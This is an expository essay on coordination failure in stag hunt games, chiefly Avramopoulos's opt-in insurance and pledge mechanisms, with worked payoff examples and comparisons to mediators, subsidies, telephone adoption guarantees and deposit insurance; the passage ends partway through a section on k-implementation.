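# Enforceable commitments, voluntary opt-in and third-party verification as remedies for coordination failure

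## Why groups get stuck in the worse of two equilibria

In a coordination failure, a group is stuck in a stable pattern of behaviour that is worse for every member than another, equally stable pattern available to it. Anyone who switches to the better pattern alone ends up worse off, so nobody switches. Economists have modelled recessions this way, and international relations scholars have done the same for mistrust between armed states.

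An outside power can break such a deadlock by changing what people gain and lose, for instance with subsidies or fines. A gentler remedy keeps the existing choices and their consequences but adds new options that people may refuse, such as insurance against being the only one to cooperate, or a vote that binds only if everybody votes. This works only if someone can enforce promises and a third party can check afterwards who cooperated. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) analyses both the insurance and the vote using game theory.

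A game consists of a set of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number for how good the result is for that player, counting both gains and losses.

### The two-player stag hunt

The stag hunt, also called the assurance game, takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Brian Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001) retells the story, in which each man hunting a deer knows he must stay at his post, but will go after a hare without scruple if one runs within reach. A hunter can catch a hare alone but not a deer.

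Avramopoulos uses a version with these payoffs, where A means cooperating (he has the adoption of a new technology in mind) and D means defecting, which here is simply sticking with the hare:

| A player's own payoff | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A | 10 | −1 |
| Chooses D | 0 | 0 |

If both players cooperate, each gets 10. A player who cooperates alone wastes the effort and gets −1. A player who defects gets 0 whatever the other does.

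A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies that no player can improve on by switching alone. Both players choosing A is one, because a player who switched to D would drop from 10 to 0. Both choosing D is another, because a player who switched to A would drop from 0 to −1. One player choosing A while the other chooses D is not an equilibrium, because either would gain by switching alone.

Both equilibria in this game are strict, meaning that any player who switches strategy alone ends up worse off. In a weak equilibrium, at least one player could switch alone without lowering their payoff. If cooperating alone gave a payoff of 0 instead of −1, both players defecting would still be an equilibrium because neither would gain by switching, but either could move to A without loss. Avramopoulos regards a weak equilibrium as a less reliable prediction than a strict one.

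The game has a third equilibrium, in which each player cooperates with probability 1/11. Each player's average payoff is then 0, no better than under mutual defection. The equilibrium is also unstable, because a player who thought the other even slightly more than 1/11 likely to cooperate would always cooperate. Researchers generally ignore it.

One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. It strictly dominates if it does better in every case. Game theorists usually assume that a rational player never uses a strictly dominated strategy. They can sometimes predict play by iterated dominance, which means removing the dominated strategies, then removing any that are dominated in the smaller game that remains, and repeating until no dominated strategies are left.

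Eliminating dominated strategies removes nothing in the stag hunt, because A is the better reply to A and D is the better reply to D. With the altered payoff of 0 for cooperating alone, A weakly dominates D because it does equally well against a defector and better against a cooperator. Eliminating D leaves mutual cooperation as the only outcome, but it also discards a Nash equilibrium, the weak one in which both players defect. Eliminating weakly dominated strategies can discard equilibria in this way, and the result can depend on the order of elimination. Eliminating strictly dominated strategies carries neither risk.

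### Ten players

Avramopoulos defines a stag hunt for larger groups by four conditions: the payoff from defecting is fixed, the payoff from cooperating rises as more others cooperate, everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, and anyone who cooperates alone does worse than by defecting. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) had already formally defined the game for any number of identical players, though Avramopoulos believed his definition was the first. The 1993 paper's examples include people deciding whether to bring their goods to a market, which is worth the trip only if others come too, and workers deciding whether to put effort into a team project.

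In a game with ten players, each player who cooperates loses 9 and gains 2 for each other player who cooperates. If k players cooperate, each cooperator gets 2(k − 1) − 9, or 2k − 11, and each defector gets 0.

| Cooperators (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each cooperator | −9 | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The break-even point lies between five and six cooperators. A player's best choice depends on how many of the other nine will cooperate. If four do, she loses 1 by joining them, and if five do, she gains 1.

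The only equilibria in definite choices are those in which all ten players defect or all ten cooperate. The argument follows van Damme and Carlsson's proof. If one to five players cooperate, each cooperator is losing and would do better to stop. If five to nine cooperate, any defector would do better to join. Both equilibria are strict by the same margin, since a player who deviates alone from either ends up 9 worse off.

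A group in which no one has switched can stay that way indefinitely, even though every member would be 9 better off if ten people switched, because each of the first five to switch would be worse off.

### Why players may not choose the better equilibrium

A group can get stuck in the worse equilibrium even when everyone knows that universal cooperation would be better for all and knows that the others know it too. Game theorists call an equilibrium payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than the alternative, and many of them have argued that rational players will reach it.

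Van Damme and Carlsson objected that this comes close to assuming that a group reasons as one person, when each player can only guess what the others will do. They described a bet that pays $10,000 if a second person, who cannot be contacted, accepts a similar bet, and loses $90,000 if that person declines. The best equilibrium is for both to accept. But accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90% sure that the other person will too, and they thought many people would hesitate even after a chance to talk it over.

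Risk dominance is a way of measuring this kind of danger. For two players, Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, multiplies what each would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the bet, leaving mutual acceptance costs each person $10,000 and leaving mutual refusal costs $90,000, so refusal is risk-dominant although acceptance is payoff-dominant. When the two players' positions are identical, the risk-dominant choice is whichever is better for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or not.

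In the stag hunt with payoffs of 10, −1 and 0, mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection and is also risk-dominant, since the products of the two players' losses from deviating alone are 10 × 10 = 100 for mutual cooperation and 1 × 1 = 1 for mutual defection. A player breaks even on cooperating if the other cooperates with probability 1/11, since 10 × 1/11 − 1 × 10/11 = 0, so this is an easy case in which even a fairly suspicious player should cooperate. Mutual defection is still a strict equilibrium, and two players who were each nearly certain that the other would defect would be right to defect, but the payoffs alone give them little reason to expect that.

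Theorists have changed their minds about the harder cases, in which payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 book on choosing between equilibria gave payoff dominance priority. According to van Damme, their arguments for this were not compelling, and they admitted as much in the postscript. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) proposed instead to estimate how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, and from that how probable each equilibrium is. Lahiri (2026), in *Stochastic Dominance and Generalized Risk-Dominance for 2×2 Coordination Games*, describes this as a reversal of the earlier priorities. Van Damme's account, which is probably more exact, is that Harsanyi stopped using payoff comparisons altogether. Either way, Harsanyi gave up the view that rational players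 pick the better equilibrium, for which he and Selten were most responsible. Avramopoulos treats the question as unresolved.

Talking does not necessarily help. In Lahiri's example of a conflict, two cooperators get 5 each, a lone cooperator gets 0, and a defector gets 4 against a cooperator and 2 against another defector. A player should cooperate only if she thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Robert Aumann pointed out, about a similar game, that even a player who means to defect wants the other to cooperate, which here raises her own payoff from 2 to 4. She will therefore promise to cooperate whatever she intends, so the other player learns nothing from her promise. Aumann's argument has less force when defecting gives a fixed payoff, as in the 10, −1, 0 game and the ten-player example. A defector there gets 0 regardless, so she has no reason either to lie or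 to tell the truth. An enforceable promise avoids this problem in both kinds of game.

With more than two players, different measures of risk start to give different answers. Van Damme and Carlsson proposed one based on slight uncertainty about payoffs. Suppose each hunter estimates the number of hares in the forest with a small error. A hunter who sees hares everywhere will give up on the deer. One who sees slightly fewer would like to hunt the deer, but worries that a companion has seen more and will give up. One who sees even fewer worries that a companion has that same worry, and so on. Van Damme and Carlsson followed this chain from both ends and found that a player should cooperate only if cooperating beats the safe option on average when every number of other cooperators, from none to all, is equally likely.

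Applied to the ten-player example, this gives the average of −9, −7, −5 and so on up to 9, which is 0, the same as defecting. Multiplying the players' deviation losses also gives a tie, since each loss is 9. If the cost of cooperating were 10 instead of 9, the average would be −1, which favours defecting, while a cost of 8 would favour cooperating. The example is useful because a group in it has no good grounds for confidence either way.

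Cooperation can be much harder to achieve in larger groups. Van Damme considers a game in which cooperating pays 1 if every player cooperates and 0 otherwise. By the averaging measure, players should cooperate only if the safe option pays less than 1/n, where n is the number of players, so the cut-off is a half for two players and a tenth for ten. Harsanyi and Selten's version of risk dominance gives a higher cut-off for ten players, about 0.18, but it also shrinks as the group grows. These cut-offs don't necessarily predict how people behave. Van Damme and Carlsson showed that if the uncertainty takes another form, with each hunter separately running a small risk of meeting a tempting hare, cooperation can remain an equilibrium even when the safe option is nearly as good as the deer. In experiments, players often fail to reach the better equilibrium.

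### How the prisoner's dilemma differs

The prisoner's dilemma is a more famous example of failed cooperation, but it is a different problem. The table with 10, −1 and 0 becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 0 to 12. Defecting then beats cooperating against both a cooperator (12 to 10) and a defector (0 to −1). Cooperating is strictly dominated, and the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Both players would still prefer to get 10 each, but that outcome is no longer stable.

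In a stag hunt, a player who is sure that the others will cooperate wants to cooperate too, so reassurance is enough. Reassurance is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. Cooperation then requires different payoffs or repeated play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated play lets a player reward or punish the other's earlier moves and so induce cooperation.

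The game that Skyrms (2024) calls the prisoner's delight is at the other extreme. Cooperating yields 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while defecting yields 2 and 0, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Changing the 0 to a 2 turns the game into a stag hunt, in which a player should cooperate only if the partner is more likely than not to do so. The same people with the same options can be in any of these games depending on one or two payoffs, and it's often hard for an outsider to tell which one it is.

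### Internet protocols nobody wants to adopt first

Avramopoulos came to the stag hunt from Internet engineering. The Internet consists of independently run networks, about 50,000 when he wrote in 2016, which find paths to one another using a protocol called BGP. BGP is vulnerable to attackers and to configuration mistakes. Engineers had designed a secure version, S-BGP, but a network that installs it alone pays for the work and gets no extra security. As more networks install it, its benefits climb quickly and overtake those of BGP. In his model, an adopter's payoff is a benefit minus a deployment cost, and the benefit depends on how many other adopters the network connects to, directly or through other adopters. He saw a similar pattern in the slow spread of IPv6, the successor to an addressing system that had run out of addresses.

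Engineers have mostly responded by trying to design technologies that benefit their earliest adopters, a property they call incremental deployability. *On incremental deployability* (Avramopoulos, 2018) argues that improvements of this kind tend to be modest, and that attempts to give deeper changes the same property by technical means alone have had limited success. Avramopoulos doubted that regulation, the obvious alternative, would be practical. Engineers would have to persuade lawmakers in every country with a large Internet presence, those lawmakers would face a harder coordination problem than the networks did, and the process would start again with each new technology.

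## What counts as a coordination mechanism

Avramopoulos proposed voluntary institutions as an alternative to regulation. He calls such an institution a coordination mechanism if it brings about the superior outcome of a stag hunt solely by adding strategies to the original game, which he calls the basis game, without changing its payoffs. Players may refuse the new strategies, but those who use them must follow the institution's rules.

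An institution does not count as a coordination mechanism if it leaves players stuck in the worse equilibrium, changes the payoffs of the choices they already had, or does not let them stay out.

### What "payoffs unchanged" means

New strategies add rows and columns to a game's payoff table. The payoffs are unchanged if the part of the larger table where everyone uses an old strategy is identical to the original table.

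*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposes an institution with this property. Each player chooses an action and may also delegate to a mediator, which can then act for them. If fewer than two players delegate, the mediator does nothing. If two or more do, it picks their actions to maximize the delegating players' total payoff, provided that none of them does worse than if nobody had delegated. The table applies this mediator to the two-player stag hunt. A+ means choosing A and delegating, and D+ means choosing D and delegating.

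| A player's own payoff | Other chooses A | Other chooses D | Other chooses A+ | Other chooses D+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A | 10 | −1 | 10 | −1 |
| Chooses D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses A+ | 10 | −1 | 10 | 10 |
| Chooses D+ | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The four payoffs at the top left make up the basis game. When both players delegate, the mediator has them both cooperate, so each gets 10, even if both had chosen D.

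The condition covers only the cases where everyone uses an old strategy. It doesn't limit what happens to someone who keeps an old strategy while others adopt a new one. McAleer and colleagues contrast their mediator with an older design, the Punishing Mediator, which uses the players who have delegated to hurt those who have not. For example, if one diner refuses to let a booking platform choose a restaurant, the platform sends everyone else to the restaurant that diner chose, so the diner may not get a table. The old payoffs are unchanged when nobody delegates, but a diner who refuses while others accept is worse off than if the platform had never offered the service.

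*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a mediator makes players legally binding offers. A player who does not know the others' payoffs cannot predict how they will behave if she withdraws, so the harm they could do her is not necessarily a credible threat.

Avramopoulos defines the stag hunt so that a defector's payoff is the same whatever the others do, which gives anyone who declines to cooperate some protection. He considers this assumption often realistic for an established technology. It is less realistic for a technology that people use to reach each other. Someone who keeps a fax machine after everybody else has scrapped theirs is worse off, even if switching was voluntary.

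### The three assumptions

Avramopoulos's two mechanisms, the insurance (a guarantee) and the vote (a conditional pledge), both depend on three assumptions:

- **A1.** Someone can enforce commitments.
- **A2.** Cooperating requires an investment, and a third party can measure what it costs each player.
- **A3.** A third party can verify afterwards whether a particular player cooperated.

Without A1, a player could buy cover and then defect, or vote to cooperate and leave the others to do it. A2 lets an insurer set the cover just above a player's cost, and lets the organisers of a vote set a penalty at least as large as the investment a defector avoids. A3 lets an insurer know when to pay and a court know whom to penalise. Checking after the event is enough, because the result affects only who owes money to whom.

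These assumptions are not part of the definition, and an institution might meet it without them. *Learning coordination through new actions* (Castro, 2023) showed that giving one player a single extra option can be enough for coordination, with no contract or enforcer. In Castro's stag hunt, one hunter can also go after partridge. That hunter does better with partridge than with hare if the partner hunts hare, but better with stag than with partridge if the partner hunts stag. Castro also assumes that the partner does better with stag than with hare when the first hunter goes after partridge.

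It is then no longer an equilibrium for both to hunt hare. The first hunter would switch to partridge, the partner would respond by hunting stag, and the first hunter would do best to join in. Castro proved that if every option is in some use at the start and players gradually shift towards whatever has been paying better, they all end up hunting stag. The weak point is the assumption that the partner would respond to partridge by hunting stag, because someone who hunts stag alone normally comes home with nothing. Castro suggests that a planner could arrange the payoffs to make this assumption true, but that brings back some of the outside intervention.

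### Tolls, subsidies, mandates and promises

The table classifies six institutions, treating an outcome as ruled out if eliminating dominated strategies, weakly dominated ones included, removes it.

| Institution | Brings about cooperation? | Leaves old payoffs unchanged? | Can players decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll on defectors | Yes, if high enough | No | No |
| Legal mandate | Yes, if enforced | No | No |
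| Subsidy for cooperators | Yes, if high enough | No | Yes |
| Unenforced talk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opt-in guarantee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opt-in conditional pledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If each defector in the two-player game had to pay 2, defecting would give −2 instead of 0, and cooperating, which gives −1, would be better even against a defector. In the ten-player game, where a lone cooperator loses 9, the charge would have to be more than 9. Avramopoulos compares his mechanisms to road tolls, which also move people to a better equilibrium, but he calls tolls more intrusive in principle. A legal mandate goes further by making defection unlawful.

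It is less clear whether subsidies count. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) considers an outside party who cannot change the rules of a game or force anyone to do anything, but whose promises of payment everyone believes. In the stag hunt, this party could promise 2 to anyone who cooperates alone. A lone cooperator would then get 1 instead of −1, so cooperating would be better whatever the other player did. Both players would cooperate, and the party would pay nothing because neither had cooperated alone.

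Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that, in a finite game where every player has at least two strategies, an outsider can bring about an outcome for free in this way exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. For any other outcome, the outsider has to pay each player the most that player could gain by deviating alone. An outsider can also bring about a bad equilibrium for free. A promise of 11 to anyone who defects against a cooperator would make defecting the better choice whatever the other player does, so both players would defect and the outsider would pay nothing.

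Their outsider must be able to observe what players did, much as in A3, and keep its own promises, but the players commit to nothing. The subsidy does not meet Avramopoulos's definition because it adds no strategies and changes the payoff for cooperating alone.

Talk fails because announcing one's intentions adds an option without changing the old payoffs or making defection a dominated strategy. Someone who always defects is sure of 0, while anyone who plans to cooperate after hearing a promise risks −1 if the promise is false. An enforceable pledge removes that risk because a player can make cooperation conditional on the others being bound to cooperate too. Avramopoulos thought that a non-binding vote might well help, because experiments show that communication improves coordination, but that no model of how people respond to such signals was precise enough to predict the vote's effect.

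### Different predictions, different verdicts

Avramopoulos acknowledges that whether an institution qualifies as a coordination mechanism depends on how one predicts play. Under the Pareto Mediator, both players defecting without delegating is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither can get more than 0 by switching alone. Someone who considers every Nash equilibrium a possible outcome would have to say that the mediator fails.

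However, D+ weakly dominates D, and A+ weakly dominates A. Eliminating D and A leaves only combinations in which both players get 10, so the mediator passes when we eliminate weakly dominated strategies. So does the conditional pledge. The guarantee passes even if we eliminate only strictly dominated strategies. The mediator's success may not extend to larger groups. McAleer and colleagues proved that delegating is weakly dominant in every two-player game, but with more players, not delegating sometimes weakly dominates delegating.

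Some methods count too many things as coordination mechanisms. Under Harsanyi and Selten's early view that rational players choose the equilibrium with the higher payoffs, even an institution that does nothing would count as a coordination mechanism, since the players would cooperate with or without it.

Avramopoulos's main test is whether players can reach cooperation through a series of individual moves, none of which hurts the player who makes it. Even unenforced talk passes this test. Suppose two players both say "no" and defect. The first can decide to cooperate if the other says "yes", which does not lower its payoff as long as the other keeps saying "no". The second then gains 10 by saying "yes" and cooperating. However, the first player has no particular reason to make the first move.

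Avramopoulos argued in 2018 that his proofs are valuable because they yield testable predictions. If someone set up one of his institutions and people still did not cooperate, at least one of his assumptions, such as that players are rational, would have to be false. The choice of method is also one of these assumptions.

### How this differs from mechanism design

In economics, mechanism design usually means designing rules that get people to reveal private preferences. Avramopoulos gives the example of William Vickrey's second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at $100 has no reason to bid $80, because her bid does not affect what she pays if she wins, and she might lose the painting to someone who bid $90. Bidders therefore bid what the painting is worth to them, and it goes to the person who values it most.

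A coordination mechanism, by contrast, starts from preferences that everyone roughly knows and is meant to move the group from one equilibrium to another. Avramopoulos calls this institutional engineering and sees it as a complement to mechanism design, which could help divide the gains. The two also differ in how much the designer controls. An auctioneer sets all the rules, but the manager of a computer network often cannot change its protocols, as Monderer and Tennenholtz point out.

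*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) describes an intermediate case in which players choose whether to use a mediator. Those who opt in report private information about themselves and receive a suggested action. They can lie in these reports, except in a stronger version where the mediator can verify them.

A2 could also reintroduce the private-information problem. If only a firm knows what a new technology would cost it, and an insurer offers cover slightly above that cost, the firm has a reason to overstate the cost. Avramopoulos avoids this by assuming that a third party can measure it.

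### Is opting in really voluntary?

Once either of Avramopoulos's mechanisms exists, simply defecting is a dominated strategy. Participation is still voluntary even though staying out is irrational, just as someone offered either $10 or $20 is not under duress when they take the $20.

Philosophers usually ask whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. Both judgements need a baseline, and Robert Nozick distinguished between what would normally happen and what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires.

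A guarantee is an offer under the ordinary baseline because a player who ignores it and defects still gets 0. It is also an offer under the moral baseline, unless the status quo is itself unjust. A toll and the Punishing Mediator are threats under the ordinary baseline.

Some philosophers think that offers can coerce as well. According to Kiener, Joel Feinberg held that an offer is coercive if refusing it would have unacceptable consequences, as when a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. Serena Olsaretti's definition of voluntariness, which Bornschein quotes, similarly depends on whether someone chose an option because they believed the alternatives were unacceptable. A dominated option can still be acceptable, as it is for a network that keeps using BGP. But villagers who will lose their homes unless everyone helps to build a dyke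 have no acceptable alternative, so on Olsaretti's account their pledges to help might be involuntary. Few theorists would call this coercion, though, since almost all think only people can coerce, and here the pressure comes from the flood.

A pledge that needs everyone's support also gives people a reason to pressure holdouts. Avramopoulos's voting mechanism reveals only whether everyone voted. That hides a holdout's identity in a group of ten, but in a group of two the other player can work out who it was.

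The right to refuse also limits the damage a badly informed institution can do. In simulations by McAleer and colleagues, players stopped delegating to a mediator that was wrong about what they wanted, and they did better than they would have under a central planner.

### Do the unchanged payoffs matter?

Avramopoulos describes his institutions as changing the incentive structure, although by definition they do not change the basis game's payoffs. These claims are compatible because defecting against a defector still gives 0, but it is no longer the best reply if insured cooperation gives slightly more.

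The formal condition can still treat two institutions differently when they are nearly identical for the players. Suppose an insurer offers free cover to anyone who promises to cooperate. Everyone who plans to cooperate would have reason to sign up, and would then face almost the same payoffs as under Monderer and Tennenholtz's subsidy. The guarantee counts as a coordination mechanism because it attaches the payment to a new strategy, cooperating with cover, whereas the subsidy attaches it to the existing strategy of cooperating and so does not count. Charging a premium would make the two institutions differ more, but the premium can be tiny.

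A more useful test might be whether everyone who ignores the institution does at least as well as if it had never existed. In a stag hunt, guarantees and conditional pledges pass, as does a subsidy that the players do not have to fund. Tolls, mandates and the Punishing Mediator fail.

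## Guarantees that pay cooperators if others do not follow

A player who cooperates alone in a stag hunt loses whatever she put in. Avramopoulos's mechanism lets her insure against that loss. She pays a small premium and promises to cooperate, and an insurer promises to reimburse her if too few others do the same. Avramopoulos proved that when this insurance is available, the only outcome that survives iterated strict dominance is that everyone cooperates and nobody buys the insurance.

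### Why everyone cooperates and nobody buys cover

The offer adds one strategy to the two-player game: X, which means cooperating with cover. If the premium is p and the payout is r, X gives a player 10 − p when the other player cooperates and r − 1 − p when the other player defects. With a premium of 0.1 and a payout of 1.2, the payoffs are:

| A player's own payoff | Other chooses A | Other chooses D | Other chooses X |
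|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| Chooses D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses X | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 |

X beats D in every column, so it strictly dominates D. This holds whenever r is greater than 1 + p and the premium is less than 10. Once D is eliminated, each player can count on the other to cooperate, with or without cover. A then gives 10 and X gives 9.9 because of the premium, so A strictly dominates X. Both players cooperate uninsured, and the insurer collects no premiums and pays no claims.

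A player can reject D by comparing her own payoffs, but to go without cover she must also trust the other player to have rejected D. If she thinks the other will defect with probability q, cover is worth buying when q × r is more than p, which here means when q is above one in twelve. A player who buys cover because she has doubts still cooperates, so she pays 0.1 and harms no one else. Avramopoulos found it surprising that everyone might cooperate without buying cover, and suggested testing whether people would behave this way.

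Insurance does not help in a prisoner's dilemma. If a player gets 12 by defecting against a cooperator but 9.9 by cooperating with insurance, they would still rather defect, however generous the cover.

### How much cover is enough

Avramopoulos has the insurer pay slightly more than the player's deployment cost, but the payout has to exceed the cost plus the premium. In the two-player game the cost is 1, so a payout of 1.05 with a premium of 0.1 would leave an insured player at −0.05 against a defector, and D would survive.

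The payout also has to make up for what the player could have had by defecting. Avramopoulos's example sets that amount at 0, but a hunter who waits all day for a deer loses the hare she could have caught as well as her effort. If the hare were worth 3 and a lone cooperator still ended up at −1, the payout would have to exceed 4.1. A third party can measure what a firm spent on equipment more easily than what it could have earned by doing something else.

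With more than two players, the contract must also specify how few cooperators trigger a payment. In the ten-player game from earlier, where each of k cooperators gets 2k − 11, three cooperators lose 5 each. If the insurer paid only a lone cooperator, these three would get no compensation, and D would not be dominated. The insurer has to pay whenever five or fewer people cooperate. The premium must also be below 1, because six cooperators get only 1 each and receive no payout.

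### What the insurer could lose

The insurer expects to pay nothing but must be able to pay if others do not cooperate. The table shows what it would owe in the ten-player game if every cooperator were covered, excluding premiums and the small extra payment that makes cooperating strictly better. The insurer can either raise each cooperator's payoff to 0 or repay each one's full outlay of 9.

| Insured cooperators | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
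|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to each before any payout | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | none |
| Total bill for topping up to 0 | 9 | 14 | 15 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Total bill for a flat 9 each | 9 | 18 | 27 | 36 | 45 | 0 |

Topping up costs at most 15, which happens when three people cooperate. The flat payout, which is closer to Avramopoulos's version, costs at most 45, when five do. But to top people up, the insurer has to know how much each cooperator benefits from the others, while for a flat payout it only has to know what each one spent.

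The flat payout also creates moral hazard, a reason for insured people to behave worse. Five insured cooperators would each have 8 after the payout. If a sixth person joined, the payouts would stop and each would have only 1, so the five would want to keep the sixth person out unless they were confident that the rest would follow. Topping up avoids this problem because no cooperator ever loses when another joins. Under either scheme, an insured player might install the new technology half-heartedly and then claim compensation.

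The guarantee works only if players believe it will be paid. In the two-player game with a payout of 1.2, a player who fears that the other will defect needs to be at least 11/12 sure that the insurer will pay. Doubling the payout would lower the confidence she needs, but it would also double the amount the insurer must be able to pay. A private insurer has little reason to set aside this money, because if the scheme works, the insurer will sell no policies. Avramopoulos thought that insurance might be less attractive in practice than his voting mechanism, mainly because the insurer would have to commit a potentially large budget.

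Full cover may be more than a group needs. The ten-player game is an exact tie on van Damme and Carlsson's averaging measure, so promising 1 to anyone who cooperates alone would tip the average in favour of cooperating, and the insurer would lose at most 1. But the prediction that players would then cooperate depends on their following a long chain of reasoning about one another's doubts. With full cover, each player can reject D without thinking about the others.

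Avramopoulos credits the idea of insuring stag hunters to a 2011 working paper by Autto, whose title mentions "stability set analysis". A conference abstract, *Hunting for stags* (2015), describes this method, which combines the payoffs with players' beliefs about what the others will do and looks for the policy that makes cooperation most likely. For two players with different payoffs, the best policy was a mixture of insurance and extra rewards for whoever had less to gain from cooperating. The abstract compares the theory with the principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew from communities that managed shared resources well. Several of her principles matched, but none involved insurance.

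### Telephones

Philip Dybvig and Chester Spatt proposed a similar guarantee in 1983 for technologies such as the telephone, which is useless to someone whose friends don't have one. As Dybvig (2023) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Multiple Equilibria*, the government would guarantee adopters a minimum number of other adopters. This eliminates the equilibrium in which nobody buys a phone, and it costs the government nothing because enough people adopt that it never has to pay.

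Late in the review process, Dybvig and Spatt learned that Jeffrey Rohlfs had published a more general model in 1974. Rohlfs's remedy was a discount for early adopters, which costs money even when it works. Suppose a sponsor in the ten-player game compensates the first cooperator for a loss of 9, the second for a loss of 7, and so on down to 1 for the fifth, after which the others gain by joining. When all ten cooperate, the sponsor has spent 25 that it doesn't get back, whereas a guarantee would have cost nothing.

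Park (2003), in *A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities*, explains that Dybvig and Spatt's guarantee is costless only because the government knows enough about people's preferences to predict how many will adopt in the best equilibrium, and can promise to pay only if fewer do. Even the best equilibrium has too few adopters, because people ignore the benefits they bring to other users, and the guarantee does not correct this. Dybvig and Spatt's separate scheme for that problem was not free.

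Park considered the case where each person's enthusiasm is private and the sponsor knows only how likely each level of enthusiasm is. Because any number of people may turn out to be keen, a guarantee will sometimes have to pay out. In Park's solution, the sponsor charges every adopter a fixed fee and shares a fixed prize among them, either equally or by lottery, so each adopter can expect more from the prize when fewer people adopt.

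The same idea works in the ten-player game. Suppose each cooperator pays a fee of 2.2 and the cooperators split a prize of 22. Three cooperators would each lose 5 from the game but gain 7.33 − 2.2 = 5.13 from the scheme, leaving them slightly better off. Cooperating also beats defecting for every other number of cooperators. If all ten cooperate, their fees exactly cover the prize.

In Park's model the sponsor can break even on average, though not with certainty. The expected cost of a target level of adoption is the expected number of adopters multiplied by the subsidy that the least enthusiastic of them needs. In the best equilibrium that would exist without a scheme, that adopter already breaks even, so the expected cost is zero. Reaching the higher level that is best for society requires a net subsidy. A private company would choose a smaller network than the one in the best equilibrium,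 because the smaller network gives it the highest expected profit.

A guarantee can also fail if the insurer underestimates the break-even point. Suppose the insurer in the ten-player game tops people up but stops paying at five cooperators, wrongly thinking that five break even. Four insured cooperators would be content, but a fifth would lose 1 and the premium, so the group would be stuck at four and the insurer would owe 12. An insurer who is unsure should err on the generous side. If the insurer also promised to pay when six or seven people cooperate, players would still reject D and all ten would end up cooperating, so the extra promise would cost nothing.

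Pande (2007), in *Coordinating Development*, reports a more pessimistic result about government schemes that depend on people's incomes. The government may be unable to guarantee the good outcome if it makes even an arbitrarily small error about the crossover point, where investing and not investing give the same income. This is probably less of a problem for Avramopoulos's insurer, which can check directly whether someone cooperated instead of inferring it from income.

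### Bank deposits

The best-known guarantee of this kind is deposit insurance. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) models a bank whose investments pay well only if it holds them to maturity. Some depositors will need their money early, but they cannot prove it, so the bank lets anyone withdraw on demand.

Suppose 100 people deposit $1 each in a bank. The bank's investments return $1.50 per dollar if it holds them to the end and $1 if it sells them early, and it pays $1.10 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 people who need money withdraw, the bank pays them $27.50, the remaining $72.50 grows to $108.75, and the other 75 depositors get $1.45 each, so they are right to wait. But if everyone tries to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after paying about 90 people, and anyone who waits gets nothing. Each depositor is then right to join the run,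 even though the bank was sound and the run leaves everybody worse off.

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a government that promises to repay depositors whatever happens removes the reason to run, so it never has to pay. They thought the government was the natural insurer because it can raise taxes, though private insurers might play a small part. Deposit insurance differs from Avramopoulos's mechanism in that depositors usually get it automatically instead of choosing whether to buy it. Another difference is that withdrawing does not have a fixed payoff, since the last people in the queue get nothing in a run.

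Dybvig considers deposit insurance more reliable than emergency lending by a central bank, because depositors may worry that the central bank will blame a bank's shortage of funds on fraud and refuse to lend. People may also distrust an insurance fund if they doubt that it has enough money or government backing. These lessons apply to other guarantees too.

Partial deposit insurance can be a bad compromise. When the American bank Continental Illinois failed, many depositors with balances above the insured limit rushed to withdraw their money. Regulators then repaid most of them anyway, so the regulators bore the cost of full insurance but got only part of the benefit.

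Dybvig also points out that when a bank's investments are risky, someone has to monitor the bank to keep it from gambling too much. The model avoids this problem by assuming safe investments. A new technology could similarly disappoint even if everyone adopted it. An insurer who pays only when too few people adopt would not have to cover that risk, but potential adopters might then find the insurance less reassuring.

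### Free promises from an outsider

Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider, who can bring about any Nash equilibrium for free, gives promises away instead of selling them. In k-implementation, their name for this kind of steering, k is the most that the outsider may have to pay when the promises work. For a single outcome z, Monderer and Tennenholtz write the lowest possible cost as

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)]

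Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff, x is any strategy she could choose, and z₋ᵢ means that everyone else sticks to the chosen outcome. The formula sums the maximum gain each player could get by being the only one to deviate from that outcome.

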